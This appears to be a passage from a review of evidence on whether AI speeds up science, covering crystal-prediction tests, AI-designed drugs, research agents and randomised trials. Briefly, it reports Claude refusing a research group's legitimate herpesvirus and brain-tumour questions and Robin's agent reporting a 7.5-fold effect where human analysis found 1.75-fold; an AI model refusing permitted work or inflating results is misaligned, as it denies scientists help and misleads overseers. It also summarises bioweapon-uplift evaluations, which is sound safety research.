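Physicists at the University of Florida have since run a stricter test, which counts a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) picked 34 three-element compounds on or near the hull in three large public databases, melted the elements together in an electric arc and reheated some samples for a week at 1000 °C.

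Eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound of the right composition, two of them in a different structure from the most stable one predicted. The team later found that three of the eight were already in the literature, after a more thorough search than the one it had done beforehand. Three others were entirely new, one was the first known structure for a composition listed in 1974, and one was a new composition in a known structure type. Among the failures, ten compounds formed disordered versions of the prediction and eleven separated into several substances. X-rays can't show whether three of the ten are really disordered, so the number of successes could in principle be eleven.

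Part of the trouble is that the databases are inconsistent. Of the 31 compounds that appear in more than one, 14 are listed as stable in one database and unstable in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe earlier tests, whose success rates range from none to nearly all.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Ordered compound formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, original claim | 58 | 41 | 41 |
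| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | no longer claimed |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Gautier's team did far better than the rest, apparently because they searched one well-understood chemical family and calculated the competing compounds themselves. Their best products were also much further below the hull than most database candidates.

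The Florida result doesn't measure AI alone, because the databases mix conventional calculations with AI-generated proposals, the team used only one way of making compounds, and the 34 candidates were not a random sample. A different recipe might produce some of the compounds that failed, as happened when the A-Lab group reground two failed samples and heated them further. Still, the Florida success rate of about 9%, on a strict definition, is a better guide to the value of a database entry than the A-Lab's original 71%.

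### Generative models and self-driving laboratories

Newer systems generate crystals directly instead of modifying known ones. The best known is Microsoft's MatterGen. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) explains that MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible crystal appears. Users can specify which elements to include or how stable the crystal should be, whereas GNoME gave researchers a long list to search.

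Most scores for these models still come from computation. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that 26.9% of 5,000 structures from a version of MatterGen were stable, unique and novel. "Stable" here meant within 100 meV per atom of the hull, while the A-Lab accepted only targets within 10. The benchmark also used a fast machine-learned substitute for DFT to settle the atoms into place. Novelty depends on the test too. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) shows one MatterGen crystal that has no match in the training data but can be made by deleting a single nickel atom from a training structure, and another that amounts to two training structures stacked together. One of MatterGen's proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, had the same problem as many A-Lab products. Di Gianluca and colleagues point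 out that chemists had made a disordered form of it by 1971.

Self-driving laboratories, which choose their own next experiment as the A-Lab does, avoid the problem of novelty when they are improving a material that people already use or want. In these projects the robots measure the useful property itself. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that one such laboratory, Rainbow, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals. It searched for the brightest and purest light at six target colours, then increased the scale of production thirtyfold. Another system varied ten settings in making perovskite devices and reached efficiencies above 23%.

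Neither result shows how long a human team would have taken, so neither measures what the AI added. A study that reported measuring this gain in a company's materials laboratory has been withdrawn. None of the studies in this section reports how many AI-predicted materials have been made and put to use, which is the most important figure for judging the value of these tools.

### From candidates to discoveries

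An estimate of discoveries has to start from the number of attempts and multiply it by the share that survives each check:

discoveries = compounds attempted × share that form × share of those that are new × share of those that are useful

The Florida test produced three new compounds (34 × 8/34 × 3/8). Nobody has measured how many of them are useful, so three is an upper limit.

Laboratories can already choose from hundreds of thousands of predicted compounds and can make only a tiny fraction of them, so a tool that improves the choice of what to make can add a lot, while one that only lengthens the list adds very little. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that eight of the eleven candidates that passed three tests formed, and none of the other 23 did. To pass, a candidate had to be rated unlikely to be disordered by a neural network, lie below the hull in one of the databases, and have a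 structure that a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms predicted would hold together.

With those tests, the team could have found the same three new compounds in 11 attempts instead of 34. At that rate, 34 attempts would have produced about nine new compounds, so losing the tests would mean losing two-thirds of the discoveries. This estimate is optimistic, because the researchers worked out the criteria after they knew the results, and a new set of compounds would probably give a lower yield. Even so, it suggests that restricting a system that proposes crystals might slow materials science only a little, while restricting one that rejects bad proposals might slow it much more.

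### AI-derived drugs in trials

Phase 1 trials test a drug candidate mainly for safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for early signs of benefit in patients, and large phase 3 trials follow. The number of AI-designed molecules, or even of those that have entered trials, is weak evidence of how many will become treatments.

The most advanced documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a paper by the drug's developers, reports that they used one AI system to choose the target, a protein named TNIK that helps drive scarring, and used AI again to generate a molecule that blocks it. They took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate for further testing. A placebo-controlled phase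 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design of the phase 2a trial, which took place in China with 71 patients. The investigators randomly assigned patients in equal proportions to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo, for 12 weeks on top of their usual medicines. The main aim was to test safety and tolerability. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

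Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, falls as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The difference of about 119 mL is encouraging because drugs for this disease normally only slow the decline.

But each group had only about 18 patients. If changes in lung capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation of 200 mL, the difference between two groups of 18 has a standard error of about 67 mL. The 119 mL difference would then be about 1.8 standard errors, short of the roughly two usually required for statistical significance. The 60 mg group was also one of three dose groups, which raised the chance that at least one would do well by luck. A further phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients,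 is too small to settle the question.

No regulator appears to have approved rentosertib. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* names three approved treatments for the disease, nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast. According to Axios, no AI-designed drug had made it through phase 3 as of April 2026, so nobody could yet estimate what share would succeed at that stage. Rentosertib can't be used to estimate that share, because it is a single case that attracted attention by getting this far.

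The 18-month design time is easier to credit to AI than the result in patients, though the developers had no comparison project. If this stage normally takes four years, AI would have saved two and a half. Patients would benefit from the time saved only if the drug passes its remaining trials. If it fails in phase 3, the faster design still has some value because the company finds out sooner and can move on to something else.

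## Case reports from AI research assistants

AlphaFold and GNoME each do one job, and scientists do the rest of the study. A research agent is a general assistant that works through several steps of a study in a row, searching papers, writing code and running other software. Much of the public evidence that agents can do science comes from case reports.

### How a research agent works

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe an agent that Google built on its Gemini language models. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as which techniques the laboratory can use. Several copies of Gemini, each with its own instructions, then divide the work:

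1. One searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among scientists.
2. Another reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would, checking whether it is plausible and new.
3. A third compares hypotheses in pairs. Winners gain rating points and losers lose them, as in chess.
4. A fourth combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading hypotheses, which then go back into the tournament.
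5. A fifth summarises the best ones for the scientist.

AI research assistants can plan experiments, but people choose which plans to follow, do the laboratory work and decide whether the results are convincing. Some assistants also analyse the resulting data and use them to propose the next round of experiments.

The ratings in the tournament come from the same kind of model that wrote the hypotheses, so a high rating doesn't show that a hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank answers from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. Each system would have averaged 2.5 if the experts had seen no difference. The advantage is small and could be due to chance, which suggests that a scientist without Co-Scientist could have got similar ideas from an ordinary chatbot.

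AI agents can also fail at routine steps. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch gene sequences from a standard virus database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a purpose-built retrieval program.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Some short stretches of DNA, called islands, move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One family of islands spreads with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage attaches to a bacterium with its tail, and each tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet these islands appear in many species.

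Microbiologists at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, why the same kind of DNA island appears in many bacterial species. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background information. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the islands use the tails of many different phages.

Co-Scientist searched the literature, wrote the hypotheses and ranked them. The microbiologists chose a question they had already answered with experiments and decided what background to supply. Comparing the hypothesis with their unpublished result is a good check because the system could not have looked the result up.

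Critics object that earlier papers already contained much of the answer. Co-Scientist reads published work, so it may have formed the hypothesis by combining ideas from those papers. Scientists often form hypotheses this way too, so the result would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence of original reasoning.

The case also doesn't show that Co-Scientist saved any time. In two days it produced only a hypothesis, which a laboratory would still have had to test. If the microbiologists had seen the hypothesis at the start, they might have avoided some wrong turns, but nobody can tell how many.

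Gottweis and colleagues also used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five drugs from its top 30, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of these, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients with this cancer. The team then asked for drugs with no previous evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, also slowed the cells' growth.

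KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three types required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 would harm the control cells at lower doses than it would harm those two types.

Four of the eight drugs worked in a dish. It is hard to judge that rate because the team did not test drugs that oncologists had chosen without the system, or drugs chosen at random. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these support only the claim that the system generated candidates that passed laboratory tests in settings guided by experts.

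### Robin and a possible eye drug

Robin, an agent from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms. Its top-ranked mechanism was that cells supporting the retina become worse at engulfing waste. It then reviewed about 400 papers and listed and ranked 30 existing drugs that might help.

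The researchers tested the top five, feeding the cells fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested because the beads were easier to get. Robin's data-analysis agent processed the measurements, and a drug called Y-27632 did well. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which is already approved in Japan for glaucoma, another eye disease.

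Ghareeb and colleagues checked Robin's analysis against their own. Robin's agent calculated that ripasudil increased the engulfing of beads 7.5-fold, while the human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an increase, but someone deciding whether to fund a trial would need to know which figure is right. The paper's main text gives the larger figure first and the smaller one in brackets.

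The idea was also close to published work. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, a drug in the same class as ripasudil, helps human retinal cells engulf material. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, and they argue that scientists often miss short steps like this one. For example, biologists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib worked by 2010, but took another ten years to discover that it can protect hearing. An agent that finds such links quickly is therefore useful, even if they look obvious afterwards. But these tests used cells in a dish, and it is still unknown whether ripasudil helps patients.

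### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic set up a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first discovery in September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude made the discovery autonomously, with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an unusual pattern of repeats in DNA and that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool.

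Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20. One agent noticed that a row of evenly spaced repeats near the gene for one of the enzymes resembled CRISPR. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a series of short RNAs.

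Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the results have not been peer-reviewed. The enzyme was already known from a jumbo phage, so Anthropic's claim of novelty rests on the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, found the results interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

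Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. By his account in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included them. Anthropic says Claude's key contribution was identifying the array of RNA molecules and the associated protein. Mestre says his group had done that more than a year earlier but had not published it.

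Mestre had also used Claude for much of this research and shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. He points out that both groups used the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria to show that the repeats are active. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biology team has no access to them. Mestre concedes that coincidences happen, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

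Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' logs would show how much people steered the search, but only Anthropic's training records could show what the model had already learned.

If Mestre's account of the dates is right, a human group had already made the discovery, and Claude's contribution to science was mainly to make it public sooner. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. By Anthropic's own estimate, the search would take an expert weeks or months, not including the laboratory work.

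The dispute also disrupted Mestre's research. He said Claude had completely changed how he did science, but he is now ending his projects with it and moving to other models.

### Results from drug companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic also published results from companies that use Claude to develop drugs. These company reports were not peer reviewed, and most of the treatments are still experimental. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* gives the main figures.

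| Company | Work done with Claude | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Shortening a component of CAR T-cells, immune cells modified to attack cancer | Component about 70% shorter, and cells made about ten times more cancer-detecting receptors | Original component |
| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies for food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month, of which 23 worked in early tests | Standard medicine, which three designs appeared to beat at one task |
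| BigHat Biosciences | Improving two antibody fragments with automated equipment | After about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, one fragment bound over ten times more tightly and the other clumped over 100 times more slowly | Original fragments |
| Enveda | Checking 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Found all 11 known problems and seven more, in under three hours instead of over 25 | Human reviewers |

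The comparisons for the first three companies show that the new molecules are better than older ones in some way, but not whether the scientists needed Claude to make them. BigHat's automated equipment might have found equally good variants with ordinary design software. Calculating a success rate from Divergence's 23 successes would require knowing how many of the 35,000 designs it made and tested.

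Enveda's result is more informative because people and Claude worked on the same documents. Paperwork like this took up to 75% of some chemists' time at work, so faster checking could free a lot of time for research.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on a task with a known answer. It gave Opus 5 raw data from a contract laboratory, of the kind chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Opus 5 returned results that matched the laboratory's in 23 and 19 minutes. It measured a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. Biologists whom Fable 5 turns away still get Opus 5, so they don't lose help with this kind of analysis.

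### Scientists' verdicts on Claude Science

Two early users of Claude Science have described it in Anthropic's publicity and to an independent journalist. In Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Stephen Francis says the tool does his group's genetic analyses of brain cancer in about a tenth of the time they used to take. His group checked the results independently. Jerome Lecoq's team used to take up to two years to write a long literature review, and he now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages.

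Mackenzie interviewed both men and Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, and heard a more mixed account. Lecoq said that the tool could not read papers behind paywalls and was worse than people at connecting distant ideas. It also needed to get better at judging the quality of each paper, because a review that only counts the studies for and against an idea can mislead readers. Francis said that Claude had refused some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours. Lau liked that the tool showed its reasoning and code at each step. All three planned to keep using it.

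These opinions come from people who chose to try the tool, two of whom got early access from Anthropic. They are good evidence that some scientists find it useful. Lecoq's ten reviews are a large increase in project output, but how much other neuroscientists learn from them depends partly on how well the tool judges evidence, which he considers a weakness.

### Agents that had to finish a study

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 carry out whole studies to answer the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days, web access, rented processors and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

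They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors were also impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

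The agents were bad at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They ran tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the problems recurred.

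Two questions, both from machine learning, are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. In two experiments at NeurIPS, the conference both original papers were written for, separate committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are well below the borderline.

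This test resembles the one Imperial's microbiologists gave Co-Scientist. In both, the judges had already worked out the answer but not published it, and the AI proposed ideas that experts had also had. Co-Scientist looked better partly because it only had to propose ideas, and people had already done the testing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to test their own ideas, and they dropped reasonable ones after weak experiments. A scientist who knows which ideas deserve a proper test would probably get more from an agent than the agent achieves alone.

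### How much a case report can prove

Success rates can't be worked out from published successes alone. Suppose a company reports five successes with its assistant and no failures. The success rate would be 50% if its customers tried ten projects, but 0.5% if they tried a thousand. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers who submit AI-written papers for peer review can likewise report only the acceptances.

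Claims about time saved can be just as hard to check. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports that Biomni, a Stanford agent that runs on Claude, analysed over 450 files of wearable-device data in 35 minutes, but the comparison figure of three weeks for a human expert is an estimate. A blind evaluation, which is a better test, found the agent's plan for a cloning experiment as good as one by a researcher with over five years' experience, though it covered only one task.

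Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin's results date from the first half of 2025. Much stronger models are now generally available, so blocking the newest ones would probably not have prevented either system's results. Repeating the enzyme search with Opus 5 would be a useful test.

The Lundberg Lab at Stanford planned a fairer test, according to Anthropic's January 2026 account. It chose a subject that scientists know little about, the genes that affect tiny antenna-like structures on cells. Human experts and Claude would each predict which genes matter. An experiment covering the whole genome would then identify those genes, so the lab could count how many each side had found and missed. To estimate the loss from a restriction, the lab would also need predictions from people working with a weaker assistant.

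## Randomised trials of AI help in research tasks

Randomised trials have a comparison group, which case reports lack, and they also record failures. The organisers list the participants or tasks before randomly assigning the AI tool, and at the end they count everyone on the list, including people who gave up.

A trial measures the effect of AI help only for the people, tool, task and comparison its organisers chose. The most informative trials cover comments on manuscripts, beginners' laboratory work and programming.

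### Feedback on 31,000 manuscripts

The largest experiment on working scientists took place in 2024. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, collected papers posted between January and June of that year on arXiv, a website for manuscripts that mostly have not been peer reviewed. They randomly split the papers within each of 150 fields into two groups. Authors in one group received an email with a private link to a language model's comments on their paper, along with alternative titles and a grammar check. Authors in the other group received no email.

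The lottery covered 34,340 papers, but 3,320 of them already had a new version online when the emails went out in June and August. Wang and colleagues dropped these papers because the feedback could not have influenced a revision that already existed. The remaining 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without came from more than 45,000 researchers in 133 countries and regions.

Over the following month, authors who got feedback posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, against 0.039 in the other group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 75 across the experiment. The estimate is also imprecise. If revisions are independent rare events, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

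The gain appeared mainly among authors who probably have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. Revisions rose by 19.9% on papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, 20.2% among less cited authors, 18.9% among early-career authors and 26.4% on papers with short reference lists. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect in the opposite groups. The estimate for authors in English-speaking countries was close to zero, but the estimates for well-cited and senior authors were too uncertain to rule out a benefit from AI feedback.

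Wang and colleagues also checked the abstracts that authors posted over the next year for signs of AI use. Among authors who had hardly used AI in their writing before, a detection program attributed 15.0% of the later text to AI in the feedback group and 14.2% in the other group. These programs make mistakes, especially on writing by non-native English speakers, but random assignment should have spread the mistakes evenly between the groups.

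One weakness is that the comparison group got no email, since any message about a paper might remind its author to fix something. Wang and colleagues think the content of the feedback mattered, because recipients went on to use more AI and their revisions leaned towards substance rather than typing errors. The first reason is weak, because an email offering AI feedback is also an advertisement for AI. The second comes from an exploratory analysis whose differences are mostly suggestive but not conclusive.

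However, the experiment's estimate includes everyone who was sent feedback, even authors who never opened the email, so it probably understates the effect on those who read the feedback.

A revised manuscript is at best a small part of a project's output, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the papers became more accurate or more useful to other scientists. Authors in both groups could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment estimates what unrequested comments from an early-2024 model added for people who could already ask for comments themselves. It provides almost no evidence about a 2026 assistant that runs analyses, but it does show that experimenters can run a trial across the whole of science.

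### Novices in a virology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could teach beginners the laboratory skills for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study was concerned with misuse, but many biologists use the same skills for legitimate work, so the results are also relevant to scientific research.

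The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and four in five were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading assistants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Everyone worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They knew the goal of each task, but had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

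The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three middle tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This null result is very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

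### Why the same data also suggest a gain

AI could help at every step without the main outcome showing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people complete each of three tasks 40% of the time without AI and 48% of the time with it. About 6% of people without AI would then finish all three, against 11% of people with it. In groups of this size, that is about five people against eight or nine, and chance can easily shift the difference by three or four. More than one time in ten, fewer people would finish all three with AI than without it.

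After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to every participant's results on all five tasks. The model used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

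The two results are consistent. One is based on how many people finished a long sequence, which only nine did, and the other averages over hundreds of single attempts at a task. But the range around 1.42 includes no effect and even some harm, and an analysis that researchers choose after a disappointing main result deserves less weight than the one they registered. The range's upper limit may be the most useful part, since it makes an average gain much above 2.6-fold unlikely for these people with these models.

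The clearest gain was in growing cells. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session, but this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because having AI may have affected who stayed.

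People with AI also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. It still suggests that AI helped people get started even when it did not help them finish.

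### What beginners say about experts

The logs show that the assistants gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single assistant, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

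Everyone in the trial was a novice, so it can't show whether experts would gain more or less from the assistant than beginners did. Experts might gain more because an experienced biologist would have spotted many of the wrong reagents and asked a better question, or less because they already know most of what the assistant told the beginners about growing cells.

Another limitation is that the participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than the models that developers restrict in 2026. Newer models with software for checking DNA should also do better at the error-prone sequence work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of what the best systems can do.

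Beginners seem to gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study as having 57 participants and using models about as old as those in Hong's trial. If the pattern holds for experts, a restriction would hinder the planning and analysis of experiments more than bench work. However, the study measured accuracy on set questions, which is far from producing finished research.

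### Programmers who felt faster

Scientists who use AI reported saving nearly seven hours a week in a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The best check on such reports comes from research on coding by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, with even odds. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, the small group provided more information than it would have if half of its members had used AI throughout. When AI was allowed, they mostly used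 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer to do the jobs with AI than without it. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them, which may help explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. They slowed down more on the parts of the software they knew best, where the assistant lacked their background knowledge.

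Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may not apply to smaller or unfamiliar projects. Other trials with programmers have found gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) discusses the METR result alongside three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, covering 4,867 professional developers. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26%, and less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise when people split the same work into more pieces, so they fixed their list of tasks before randomising.

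METR repeated its trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Its *February 2026 update* reports the results below, where negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new to the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

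The second trial suggests that AI saves time, but both of its intervals include no change. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason, and one said they avoided submitting jobs that would take them 20 hours alone but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each job took.

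So the 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between perceived and measured speed may still exist, but nobody has measured it again on the same scale. In a 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and doctoral students, the typical respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

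The METR trial shows that capable professionals can be wrong about whether AI saves them any time at all, even just after finishing the work. But it would be wrong to subtract its gap of 40 percentage points from whatever scientists report. The gap comes from 16 programmers working on software they knew well, and a geneticist analysing unfamiliar data may judge the time saved better or worse. Self-reports also don't always become more favourable with use. In Hong's trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

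### No trial of working scientists at the bench

No published trial appears to have randomly given some working biologists, chemists or materials scientists a 2026 AI assistant and measured the research they produced. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks since 2023. Apart from Hong's, the laboratory trials in its list are pilots with eight and ten people. Larger studies with experts tested written plans instead of laboratory work. An OpenAI trial in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild gain. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a clearer gain in a trial where 33 PhD-level biologists planned a biological attack on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though none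 of the plans was fully workable.

Trials of academic writing come closer to ordinary research, though not to the restricted subjects. Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, randomly gave some of 22 early-career social scientists access to GPT-4 during a three-day event. With so few people, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a trial of AI help with writing and literature searches that would also test whether stronger or weaker researchers gain more.

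The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the help attackers could already get. This comparison matters most for restrictions because the help Beam adds is also what legitimate users would lose if it were withheld. The study was too small to give a statistically significant answer and tested nothing in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

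The same design would suit working scientists. A developer could randomly assign biologists who have passed its checks to either the restricted model or the weaker one that blocked users get, then compare their results after some months. Nobody would have to give up AI, so fewer keen users would drop out than in METR's second trial.

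## The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory, and what has replaced it

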